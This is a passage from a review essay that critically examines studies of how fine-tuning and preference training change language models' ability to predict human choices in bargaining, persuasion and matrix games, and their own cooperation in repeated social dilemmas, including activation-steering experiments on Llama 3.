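The base model gives the accepted offers an average of 0.55 and the rejected ones 0.35, so its correlation with the participant's choices is 0.89. The tuned model averages 0.85 for both, so its correlation is 0 despite its high confidence. Within each pair, the model with the higher correlation wins.

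### Base models win in repeated interaction

With 120 pairs and four kinds of game there are 480 possible comparisons, but the main result uses only 235. The researchers dropped a comparison unless both models put at least 80% of their probability on valid answers and at least one of them reached a correlation of 0.3. Their appendix also gives the counts without these filters:

| Game | Base wins – tuned wins | Without filters |
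|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 – 4 | 100 – 20 |
| Persuasion | 32 – 4 | 87 – 33 |
| Negotiation | 25 – 1 | 94 – 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 – 13 | 99 – 21 |
| Total | 213 – 22 | 380 – 100 |

Some filtering makes sense, because when neither model predicts human choices, noise determines which one wins. But filtering also inflates the ratio of base wins to tuned wins, from just under four to one to almost ten to one. The effect is clearest in persuasion, where the correlation threshold removed 13 of the 17 tuned wins but only 3 of the 35 base wins among pairs that gave enough valid answers.

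The direction of the result is the same under every combination of thresholds in the appendix. The tiny p-values are less trustworthy, because the test treats the pairs as independent and many are closely related. For example, Meta's tuned Code Llama 7B is in two pairs, one with the general base model and one with a base version specialised in Python.

Winning also doesn't mean predicting well. Only four pairs included a model with a correlation of 0.5 or more, all of them in matrix games, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for just a quarter of the variation in people's choices. Llama 3.1 8B is a fairly typical example:

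| Correlation with human choices | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Persuasion | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Repeated matrix games | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| Lotteries | 0.19 | 0.67 |

(The persuasion row is one of the tuned wins that the threshold removed.)

Greater determinism in tuned models, which would make them miss the noise in human behaviour, can't explain the negative correlations. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) considers this explanation for a similar finding. Pushing a prediction of 60% up to 95% and one of 40% down to 5% exaggerates the differences between situations but keeps them in the same order. A negative correlation means that the order has partly reversed. In bargaining, the tuned Llama 3 70B scored −0.36 and its base version 0.35, so reversing the tuned model's predictions would have made them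 as good as the base model's. The tuned model had learned something relevant about the offers but linked it to acceptance in the wrong direction.

Larger models had larger gaps between their base and tuned versions. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation with human choices grew from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In matrix games, it grew from 0.04 to 0.11. If the gap arose because tuning works poorly on small models, it should have shrunk as models got larger.

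The researchers also split the results by the rules of each game, such as the stakes or whether players could send messages. They report an advantage for base models in every setting except bargaining with a very impatient first proposer, where the count was 10 to 7. Some persuasion settings had no results because no pair passed the filters, for example when the product cost $1 million or when the buyer cared only about the current round.

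### Tuned models win when there is no history

The one-round games were 2,416 computer-generated matrix games with about 93,000 human decisions. The tuned models won 57 comparisons to 14 and led in all 12 types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. They also won 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player.

A similar reversal appears within the longer games:

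| Base wins – tuned wins | Round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 – 61 | 82 – 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 – 39 | 56 – 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 – 30 | 31 – 8 |

The tuned models' lead in round 1 is statistically clear only in bargaining, and the leads in the other two games could easily be due to chance. But the swing from the first round to the later ones is large in all three games. It also occurs in the prisoner's dilemma, where tuned models were ahead 20 to 12 over the first three rounds and then lost 93 to 23 over the next four.

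Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that the accumulating history causes the difference. They also use the reversal to reject the idea that tuning damages a model's general abilities, since a damaged model should lose everywhere. This argument is convincing against general damage, but it leaves at least two other explanations open.

One possible explanation is selection. Bargaining and negotiation games end as soon as somebody accepts, so a game reaches the later rounds only if a player has already rejected an offer. In Ariel Rubinstein's classic theory of such bargaining, fully informed rational players agree in the first round. A second-round decision therefore usually means that somebody departed from the theory, and a model that leans towards the theory should predict those decisions less well even if it follows the history perfectly. Selection can't explain everything, because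 the reversal also appears in the persuasion games, which run for 20 rounds whatever the buyer does.

The other possible explanation for the base models' advantage is copying. From round two onwards, the model's input includes the participant's earlier decisions. Base models are very good at continuing patterns, and people often repeat themselves. In the network experiment that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated, people on the grid repeated their previous move 64% of the time. A base model could therefore often get the next move right by predicting a repeat, without representing anything like trust or revenge. Comparing the models with a simple rule that always predicts a repeat would show how much of the advantage comes from copying. The researchers who compared the 120 pairs leave open which aspect of repeated play drives the result.

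The one-round result is questionable. The appendix lists every model's correlation with human choices in these games, and none is higher than 0.16. Yet the paper reports that tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, which had a correlation of 0.62 with human choices. Those two figures suggest a correlation of around 0.25 (0.41 × 0.62) between the predictions and the choices. Unless the appendix lists some other quantity, the tuned models won these games with predictions that barely correlated with human choices. The lottery result is more reliable, since many models there had correlations between 0.5 and 0.8.

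### Changing the prompt

Base models continue documents and tuned models answer requests, so a prompt that suits one may put the other at a disadvantage. The standard prompt specified a structured data format for the decision, which a base model can complete like any other text. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart required every tuned model in the study to have a chat template, the layout of instructions and replies used in its training, so that they could test it in that format. They report that the base models' advantage is robust to changes in the prompt's wording and format.

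They tried 14 versions of the prompt. Four produced too few valid answers to analyse, including three that replaced the structured format with plainer endings such as "Answer:". The other ten were the standard prompt, one that swapped the order of "accept" and "reject", and eight that changed the role or the framing. Some of these eight asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, or to take the view of an outside observer. Others told it to act as someone selfish, emotional, inexperienced or committed to fairness, or as an expert in behavioural economics.

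None of these instructions closed the gap. The most informative failure was the request to predict a participant's choice. If a tuned model understood people well but did badly under the standard prompt because it gave the choice it would make itself, asking for a prediction should have helped a great deal.

Telling a tuned model to be selfish didn't improve its score, but this result is harder to interpret. Correlation ignores a shift that is the same in every situation, so the instruction could have corrected a tendency to expect too much cooperation without raising the score. The test shows that the instruction doesn't help a tuned model predict when people cooperate or accept, but not whether the model had that tendency to begin with.

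The prompt that dropped the dialogue history could have helped distinguish between the explanations for the base models' advantage, but it was one of the four that failed.

### Normative and descriptive models

The paper's explanation depends on the distinction between descriptive and normative models of behaviour. A descriptive model represents what people actually do, including when they are spiteful or inconsistent, while a normative model represents what they should do by some standard. Someone designing an assistant may well want a normative model, but a social scientist simulating a population needs a descriptive one.

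Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart argue that post-training moves models from the first kind towards the second. Raters reward answers they approve of, and training on those rewards shifts the model's distribution towards such answers. Retaliation and bluffing are common among people, but raters are unlikely to recommend them, so the tuned model gives them too little probability. In a single decision with no history, people have nobody to punish and no reputation to protect, so they stay closer to the standard. The tuned model's bias then does no harm to its predictions, or even improves them.

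The general logic holds even when the training data contains no machine-written text. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) considers preference tuning in which people supply all the answers and judgements. If the starting model already matches human behaviour, any reward that favours some answers over others moves it away. If it doesn't, tuning can bring it closer, but the model matches human behaviour only when the reward encodes exactly the mismatch. The results for Llama 3.1 8B loosely fit this pattern. Tuning made its predictions much worse in bargaining, where the base version was at its best, and much better for lotteries, where the base version was poor.

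The direction of the bias still depends on raters' preferences, which Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart infer but do not measure. The paper lists reciprocity among the behaviours that raters would not endorse, although most people consider returning a favour good conduct.

"Normative" also covers two standards in the paper, the Nash equilibrium and what raters find decent, and the sample game with Alice and Bob shows that these can differ widely. Bob makes the offer in round ten, and since Alice gets nothing if she refuses, he can keep almost all of the $1,000. In round nine, Alice therefore has to offer him $900, which is what $1,000 one round later is worth to him. Working back to round one, she has to offer him about $590. A purely selfish and rational Bob would reject her offer of $100, even without spite. A model that predicted he would accept might meet the raters' standard, but its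 prediction would be further from the equilibrium than the choice of a human who rejected the offer out of anger.

Results from actual play suggest the same conclusion. *GLEE* compares how much human participants and 13 language models earned in its games. People earned either more than all the models or less than all of them, depending on the game and the role they played. If models differed from people only in being nicer, the pattern would probably be more regular.

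### Equilibrium and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The two standards conflict most sharply in the prisoner's dilemma, where raters who like cooperative answers would push a model's predictions towards cooperation, and a bias towards the equilibrium would push them towards defection.

The evidence on one-round games supports the second. Across all 12 game types, tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, against 0.28 for base models, and the tuned version was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs. The study is therefore awkward to cite as evidence of cooperative bias, because the equilibrium choice in a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

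It doesn't establish the opposite bias either. The averages combine all 12 types of game, so a model could be closer to the equilibrium overall while predicting more cooperation in the dilemma. The equilibrium is also a questionable benchmark for the third of the games that have several equilibria. For these, the researchers used the mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise. In a stag hunt, for example, hunting a hare might always earn 2, while hunting a stag earns 4 if both players do it and nothing otherwise. In the mixed equilibrium, each player hunts the stag half the time. If the stag's value doubles to 8, most people would presumably hunt it more often, but the equilibrium probability falls to a quarter, because a smaller chance of a partner is now enough to make the stag as attractive as the hare.

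The repeated prisoner's dilemma could in principle show whether the tuned models expect too much defection or too much cooperation, but the base models' wins of 93 to 23 in the middle rounds and 92 to 27 in the last three are compatible with either error. As *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* notes, rational selfish players who know the number of rounds defect throughout. Real people cooperate some of the time, so a model that expected everyone to defect would predict them badly, as would one that expected everyone to cooperate.

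The appendices don't show which error the tuned models made, because they give wins, correlations and the probability placed on valid answers, but not how much cooperation each model predicted. The correlations for each pair also combine the prisoner's dilemma with the Battle of the Sexes, where neither option counts as cooperation.

Negative correlations, such as the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's −0.15, could mean that the model is too forgiving and predicts cooperation just after a betrayal. They could equally mean that it predicts defection when people were trying to restore trust. Comparing the average predicted cooperation with the human rate in each round would distinguish these explanations, and the probabilities the researchers already collected are enough for this comparison.

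### Human players, machine opponents

All 120 pairs consist of open-weight models, because developers of closed models don't release the base versions. The largest model has 72 billion parameters. The gap grows with model size, which suggests that the effect wouldn't vanish in somewhat larger models, but post-training at the leading laboratories has changed a good deal since most of these models came out.

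The people in the study were also playing against machines. Every opponent on the GLEE platform was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which participants knew only by a player's name. In the matrix games, the experimenters told participants that they might face a person or an artificial agent. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart argue that people who weren't certain of facing a machine had less reason to behave unnaturally. That argument addresses what participants believed, but their decisions also depended on what the opponent did, and a tuned model may make politer or more even-handed offers than a person would.

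In the matrix games, the opponents' strategies came from GPT-4, which in the original tests never cooperated again after a single defection. If it played the same way against participants, many of the human defections in later rounds were responses to an unusually unforgiving partner, whereas two people might have returned to cooperating after a defection. A base model that predicted continued defection would score well on this data but could do worse on games between people.

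Finally, predicting moves differs from playing the game. For each prediction, the model was given the history that a real participant had produced, so its own mistakes never carried over into the next round. In a simulation, an agent's own moves become part of the history. If it wrongly defects in round two, its partner may retaliate, and the rest of the game then differs from anything in the human data. A base model can predict individual moves more accurately than a tuned model and still produce unrealistic games when it plays all ten rounds itself. A tuned model might predict that a stranger will defect and cooperate with them anyway.

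## Cooperation at each stage of training in seven model families

In *COOPSHIFT*, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested seven families of open-weight models at three stages: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the version after further training on preferences or rewards. In most of the repeated games, base models cooperated most, and most of the decline appeared after SFT, before any preference tuning. If human feedback makes models cooperative, they should instead cooperate more after that stage of training than before it.

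### Three versions of each model

The families are OLMo 3, SmolLM2, Tülu 3, Zephyr, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade, each with three versions. Tülu starts from Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr from Mistral 7B and Nemotron from Qwen3 8B. The last version is preference-tuned by DPO in the first four families and by RLHF in InternLM2 and Nemotron. For the last version of DeepSeekMath, the developers instead used reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics.

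Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt showed them either the last two or the last forty rounds, and every model, including the base models, wrote a short rationale before choosing. The seven games included the public goods game and the trust game. In the donation game, each of three players can give up, for example, 0.6 points so that each of the others receives 0.6. A player always scores higher within a round by keeping the points, but all three gain if everyone donates.

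The table shows average cooperation with forty visible rounds. The last column includes DeepSeekMath's mathematical version.

| Game | The cooperative action | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Paying into the pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common-pool resource | Taking little from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Paying to benefit the others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
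| Volunteer's dilemma | Paying for something everyone gets if at least one player pays | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Joining a project that pays only if enough players join | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveler's dilemma | Making a high claim | 40 | 67 | 62 |

The donation figures barely changed with the size of the benefit to others. Across four benefit sizes, base models cooperated 53 to 54% of the time, SFT models 13 to 16% and preference-tuned models 9 to 12%. In the trust game, both tuned versions also cooperated less than the base models on average.

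The traveler's dilemma shows the opposite pattern. Two players each name an amount, and both receive the lower one, with a bonus for the player who named it and an equal penalty for the other. Each player therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other. Tuned models claimed far more than base models. The table gives the average claim on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100.

### What SFT and preference tuning each contribute

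Cooperation in the donation game fell by 44 points, and separate tests of the SFT versions show that SFT accounts for 40 of them.

Preference tuning appears to contribute even less when DeepSeekMath is excluded. In the table's five two-choice games where all players have the same role (all but the traveler's dilemma), the last training stage lowered cooperation by an average of 3.5 percentage points across the seven families. Most of that drop comes from DeepSeekMath, whose mathematical training cut contributions to the public good from 36% to 4%. In the other six families, whose last stage was preference tuning, cooperation fell by an average of only 0.5 points.

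That small average combines large increases and large decreases. In Zephyr, preference tuning raised contributions to the public good from 54% to 89% but lowered donations from 27% to 15%. The two families trained with RLHF in the strict sense also changed in opposite directions, with average cooperation rising by about 8 points in InternLM2 and falling by about 7 in Nemotron. On this evidence, RLHF has no consistent effect on cooperation in repeated games.

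Research on models' stated opinions suggests why SFT might matter more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tracked their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration. SFT largely set the models' stances, often early in training, and the direction depended on the example answers. A Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became much more neutral on immigration, while the same model trained on a synthetic set of instructions became more supportive.

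Standard preference tuning then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in its data expressed nearly the same values. Preference tuning did shift the models' stances when the researchers built pairs of answers with clearly different values. Similarly, preference tuning may do little to change how a model plays games if the data rarely pairs a cooperative answer with a selfish one. This remains a conjecture, because expressing opinions on immigration differs from choosing moves in a game, and *COOPSHIFT* doesn't examine what the seven families were trained on.

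### One decision and two hundred rounds

Preference tuning looks more favourable to cooperation when a model makes only one decision. The table shows how many percentage points more (or less) the preference-tuned versions cooperated than the SFT versions:

| Game | One decision | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Common-pool resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
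| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Traveler's dilemma | +2.5 | −5.5 |
| Trust | −3.9 | +0.2 |

Most of the one-decision differences are small compared with the variation among families. The exception is the public goods game, where the difference has a 95% interval of about 2 to 15 points. The change from one-decision to repeated games is clearest in the volunteer's dilemma, where the difference shifted against the preference-tuned version in all seven families.

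These differences don't show whether preference tuning raises cooperation above the base model's level. The appendix gives one-decision rates for a base model only in the Nemotron family, where average cooperation over the five two-choice games was 55% for the base model, 40% after SFT and 56% after RLHF. The RLHF version therefore cooperated 16 percentage points more than the SFT version, but only one point more than the base model.

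Preference tuning may therefore still have a narrower effect, making isolated decisions more cooperative than they were after SFT. That would fit some of the early evidence for cooperative bias, such as GPT-3.5's 65% cooperation rate in one-round prisoner's dilemma games, but it wouldn't explain generosity that lasts through a long game.

### The memory curse

Cooperation in long games also depends on how many past rounds the players can see. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven tuned models play four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. They varied the number of visible past rounds from 0 to 80. In the prompt, they gave the chance of another round as 99% and told the models to maximise their long-run payoff.

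In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew, a pattern the researchers call the memory curse. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with two past rounds visible and 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 90% or higher whenever two or more past rounds were visible. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

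The 18 cases vary widely in severity. In the trust game, Mistral 7B's cooperation fell only from 38% to 35%, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 93% to 7%. Larger models therefore did not reliably avoid the decline, although GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see at least one past round.

#### Replacing the history

A longer history could lower cooperation because long prompts confuse the models, or because of what the history contains. To separate the two, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the most recent ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table shows cooperation in the trust game:

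| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |

The prompts in the last two columns contained the same number of rounds, so length alone can't explain the low cooperation with 80 real rounds. If the invented records had only hidden old defections, the models should have cooperated about as much as they did with a two-round memory (first column). All five cooperated more, so the invented cooperation itself had an effect.

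The models seem to follow the record in either direction. The experiment can't distinguish a player who has learned to trust a partner from a model that merely continues the pattern in its prompt, since both would follow the record. The effect faded quickly as real rounds returned. With 40 real and 40 invented rounds, Gemma was back at 11% and Llama 4 Scout at 12%.

Leaving out the written reasoning usually made the decline smaller. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 with 80 visible rounds of the trust game cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% when it reasoned first. But cooperation can also decline without reasoning. In the same game, GPT-OSS-120B answering directly fell from 91% cooperation with two visible rounds to 2% with 80.

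#### Training the curse away

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 passages of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they discussed future rounds. With 80 visible rounds, the model's contributions rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%, although the training data contained no trust games.

They interpret this as evidence that thinking about the future protects cooperation. However, 98% of the reasoning they selected for this style ended in a cooperative move, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Under either interpretation, the experiment was a form of supervised fine-tuning that raised cooperation. The fall after SFT in the seven families in *COOPSHIFT* therefore probably comes from the particular examples their developers used, and different examples could have had the opposite effect.

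### How the curse grows with training

*COOPSHIFT* measures the memory curse at each stage by comparing games where models see two past rounds with games where they see forty. On average across the six two-choice games (including the trust game), the longer history lowered cooperation by 1 point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after preference tuning.

Training added 10 points to the decline, 7 of which were present after SFT. With only seven families, the 7-point estimate is uncertain (95% interval about −13.7 to −0.2). The further 3 points after preference tuning could be due to chance (interval −6.9 to +1.2). InternLM2 showed the opposite pattern, as the longer history lowered cooperation by 7.6 points in its base model and by less than 3 in both tuned versions.

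Feedback between the players may explain how a modest change in behaviour produces a large decline. If one player stops cooperating after a defection, the others see another defection in their history and may stop as well. Each defection stays in every player's prompt for forty rounds when forty rounds are visible, compared with two when only two are. If SFT makes a model slightly quicker to stop cooperating or slower to resume, the effect can build up over 200 rounds.

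### Do the base models really cooperate?

A base model could have a high cooperation rate even if the payoffs had no effect on its choices. In *The Memory Curse*, the cooperative action was labeled A0 and the selfish one A1 in every two-choice game. *COOPSHIFT* builds on the same framework. If it kept these labels, a model that always answered "A0" would appear perfectly cooperative.

The base models' results differ enough between families to examine this possibility. Depending on the settings, contributing to the public good cost a player between 0.2 and 0.6 points:

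| Base model | Public goods, cost 0.2 | Public goods, cost 0.6 | Donation | Assurance | Traveler's dilemma (claim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 99% | 96% | 99% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 (Tülu) | 98% | 98% | 89% | 99% | 27 |
| Mistral (Zephyr) | 48% | 48% | 48% | 73% | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 38% | 42% | 41% | 37 |
| OLMo 3 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 96% | 86 |
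| Qwen3 (Nemotron) | 17% | 13% | 1% | 100% | 58 |

SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 contributed almost every time, even when it cost three times as much. This alone doesn't prove indifference, because a player determined to cooperate would also ignore the cost. The traveler's dilemma helps distinguish the two, because in *The Memory Curse* its first option, A0, was the lowest and least cooperative claim. SmolLM2 made claims close to the lowest allowed, as it would if it chose the first option in every game, whereas a determined cooperator would have claimed a high amount. DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 also made low claims, though less consistently.

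Mistral and InternLM2 also didn't respond to the cost, but they contributed a little under half the time. Their choices looked nearly random, although Mistral cooperated more in the assurance game and InternLM2 responded to the longer history.

The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models are the exceptions, as they clearly distinguished between the games. They hardly ever donated, which is the best choice within a single round, but nearly always joined the assurance project, where joining is worthwhile if the others join too.

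Other research makes indifference plausible for the remaining models. *RBCorr* (2026), which tests a correction for models' bias toward particular answer labels, found that instruction-tuned versions generally spread their answers more evenly across the options than base versions did. In tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.1 8B never chose option 2. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger base models often answered survey questions almost at random, regardless of how people in the United States had answered.

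#### How much of the decline remains

Leaving out SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu shows how much depends on them. The table again covers forty visible rounds, and its last row averages the five two-choice games without the trust game:

| | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, all seven families | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Public goods, remaining four | 28% | 38% | 47% |
| Donation, all seven families | 54% | 14% | 10% |
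| Donation, remaining four | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| Five games, all seven families | 68% | 41% | 38% |
| Five games, remaining four | 46% | 41% | 42% |

In the public goods game, cooperation now rises at both stages instead of declining. Averaged over the five games, most of the decline disappears. This comparison is itself biased, because it removes the families whose base models scored highest. Those models may also have cooperated for other reasons, and researchers who examined the internals of Llama 3 found that it leaned towards cooperation even before tuning. Still, the large overall decline comes mainly from counting three base models' near-constant answers as cooperation.

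The growth of the memory curse depends less on those three families. In the other four, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 3 points in base models, 7 after SFT and 9 after preference tuning. A model that always gives the same answer can't react to its history, so some of the growth in the full sample probably comes from models learning to use the information in the prompt at all.

If the base models' answers are uninformative, *COOPSHIFT* is weak evidence that post-training makes models selfish, but that doesn't mean RLHF makes them generous. The SFT models can serve as the baseline for testing RLHF's effect because they do respond to costs. Their contributions fell by about 10 points as contributing became more expensive. Compared with that baseline, preference tuning had almost no average effect on repeated play in the six families that received it.

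### Training after RLHF

Nemotron's developers released further checkpoints, so its history can be followed past RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes RLHF as a preliminary step before separate rounds of reinforcement learning for different skills. Average cooperation in the five two-choice games changed as follows:

| Checkpoint | One decision | 2 visible rounds | 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
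| Base | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| SFT | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| RLHF | 56% | 58% | 39% |
| Instruction following | 67% | 64% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 66% | 65% | 54% |
| Programming | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Software engineering | 62% | 62% | 52% |

With forty rounds visible, cooperation rose most, by nearly 15 points, when the model was trained to obey explicit constraints on its answers. The reward used in this stage has no obvious connection to sharing or trust. The model also lost most of its sensitivity to payoffs. Before this stage, making cooperation less attractive lowered the cooperation rate by about 13 points across the range tested. Afterwards, the same change lowered it by less than 1 point. The sensitivity returned during the later stages, while cooperation stayed above 50%.

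With forty visible rounds, RLHF lowered cooperation, and a later stage without human preferences raised it. The final model is more cooperative than its base version in all three columns, so someone who compared only those two models might attribute the increase to human feedback. These results come from only one family, and each stage built on the one before, so instruction-following training might have a different effect elsewhere.

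### Small models and no human players

The models in *COOPSHIFT* have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants. *The Memory Curse* tested models with up to 120 billion parameters but no base versions, so it can't show whether training has the same effects at that size. The results from the seven families also may not apply to newer models. *CoopEval* found that newer models consistently defect in one-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason first.

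Neither study had people play its games under the same rules, so *COOPSHIFT* can show that training changes cooperation but not which version has a cooperative bias. A decline over time might even make models more realistic. People's contributions in repeated public goods games often fall too, partly because many people give less than the others did. The human evidence on memory is a poor match. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues that both papers cite, people cooperated most when they saw an intermediate number of past encounters, but they never saw more than four.

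The missing human benchmark could change the conclusion. If people cooperated 30% of the time in the donation game, the average base model would be more cooperative than people and both tuned versions would be less. If people cooperated 5% of the time, all three would have a cooperative bias, and training would have reduced it.

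## A cooperative signal inside Llama 3, before and after tuning

Counting moves can't show whether a base model that nearly always picks the cooperative option is responding to the game at all. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos instead tracked how the choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect" develops inside Meta's Llama 3 as it processes a prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter version, they found a strong lean towards cooperation before any tuning. The tuned version has the same lean but reverses it in its last layer.

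### Cooperation in a named prisoner's dilemma

First, four tuned models each played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves for 50 rounds. The prompt named the game, called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", and told each model to maximise its own total payoff over many rounds. It also stated that the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

The table shows the Nash distance, which is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate.

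| What the prompt asked for | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an action (direct prompting) | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then an action | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Optional private reasoning, then an action | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

Under direct prompting, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while Llama 3 8B cooperated about 2% of the time. With step-by-step reasoning, the larger models defected much more often, and Llama 3 70B defected in every round. Qwen2.5 32B varied so much between runs (standard deviation 0.75) that few runs were close to its average.

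Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's description of full cooperation as a complete failure to play Nash holds only for a single round. Against a partner who follows Grim Trigger, defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 once, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If the chance of another round is at least 50%, defecting doesn't raise the player's expected score, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The study also had no human players, so its distances don't measure cooperative bias.

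Games between different models suggest that the larger ones cooperate conditionally. When a larger model played Llama 3 8B, the average distance was at most 0.09, so the larger model could have cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. Llama 3 70B's play in Fontana and colleagues' experiment also suggests conditional cooperation.

### Reading the choice layer by layer

Llama 3 represents each token of the prompt (a word or part of one) as a long vector of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. These scores determine the probability of each possible next token. The logit lens is a technique that applies this last step early:

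1. Take the vector at the final position after some layer.
2. Apply the model's own rescaling and scoring matrix, as if no layers remained.
3. Keep only the scores for "Cooperate" and "Defect", and convert them into two probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

The probability of cooperation is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the score for "Cooperate" minus the score for "Defect". If g is 3, the probability is 95%, and if the scores are equal, it is 50%.

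The researchers averaged the results over 50 prompts with an invented history of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players always defected. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. "Defect" was the more likely answer through layer 23. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 at layer 30 and fell to 0.39 at the last layer. In both larger models, the probability of cooperation peaked at 0.97, then ended at 0.82 in Llama 3 70B and 0.59 in Qwen2.5 72B.

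Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that the size of this final correction tracks the models' behavior. They compare the final values with play after step-by-step reasoning, because the lens prompts also asked for it. They describe Llama 3 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but a distance of 0 means constant defection. Llama 3 70B therefore had the highest final probability of cooperation but cooperated least, so the results do not support their claim.

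The final values also don't quite represent decisions, because the prompts asked for reasoning first and an action word was not the natural next token. When allowed to continue, the tuned 8B model wrote "Please respond with your answer" instead of choosing. The 0.39 therefore compares two words when the model was about to write something else. The lens prompts also lacked the chat format used in the actual games.

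Values from earlier layers are even harder to interpret, because the lens applies the final scoring step to vectors that later layers have yet to transform. It can miss information those vectors contain, as Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) show in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*. At the point where three models were processing their own payoffs, a classifier trained on the vectors could partly detect which action the payoffs favoured, while the lens was near chance. An early lead for "Defect" is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3 computes the equilibrium and then overrides it.

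### Steering and clamping

Researchers can test whether an internal signal affects the choice by changing only that signal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos computed a direction, v, by taking the average vector at layer 22 for one set of prompts, subtracting the average for a contrasting set, and scaling the difference to length 1.

Steering adds a multiple of v to the vectors at every position in layers 20, 22 and 24. Clamping changes only the vector h at the final position in layer 22:

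new h = h − (h·v)v + cv

The product h·v measures how far h already points along v. The formula replaces that amount with a chosen amount, c, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

Both methods changed the tuned 8B model's choice. Clamping raised the probability of cooperation from 0.000 at c = −30 to 0.925 at c = +30, rising at each of the 20 values tested, and the model's text stayed fluent. Steering had a similar range, but strong steering reduced the text to repetition.

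The prompts and weights were identical throughout, so the change in the vector must have caused the change in the probabilities. The lens alone can't establish this because it doesn't alter the model's activations. The experiment shows that the direction can shift the model's choice, but not that the model normally relies on it. For example, Ferraz and colleagues found that in the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, strengthening an internal signal of which action has the higher payoff shifted the model's preference, although natural variation in that signal had no reliable link to its choices.

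The control experiments also make it unclear what v represents. Repeating the extraction on three new sets of prompts gave three nearly identical directions, all almost at right angles to the original. Clamping these to +30 gave cooperation probabilities of only 0.08, 0.51 and 0.21. Random directions had large effects too, and clamping two of them to −30 raised cooperation to 0.79 and 0.86. The original direction stands out for its steady effect, but the extraction method doesn't reliably find it.

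Calling v a cooperation direction is also questionable. In a stag hunt, adding v pushed the model towards the hare, the safe choice that needs no partner, but a general cooperation signal should have favoured the stag. The researchers reasonably take this result as evidence that v doesn't merely encode the word "Defect".

They also say their account explains a result from *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), where steering towards altruism worked better than steering away from it. But in their own experiment, steering away from cooperation had the larger effect. A dose of −5 cut the probability of cooperation from 0.39 to 0.005, while +5 raised it only to 0.51.

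### The model before tuning

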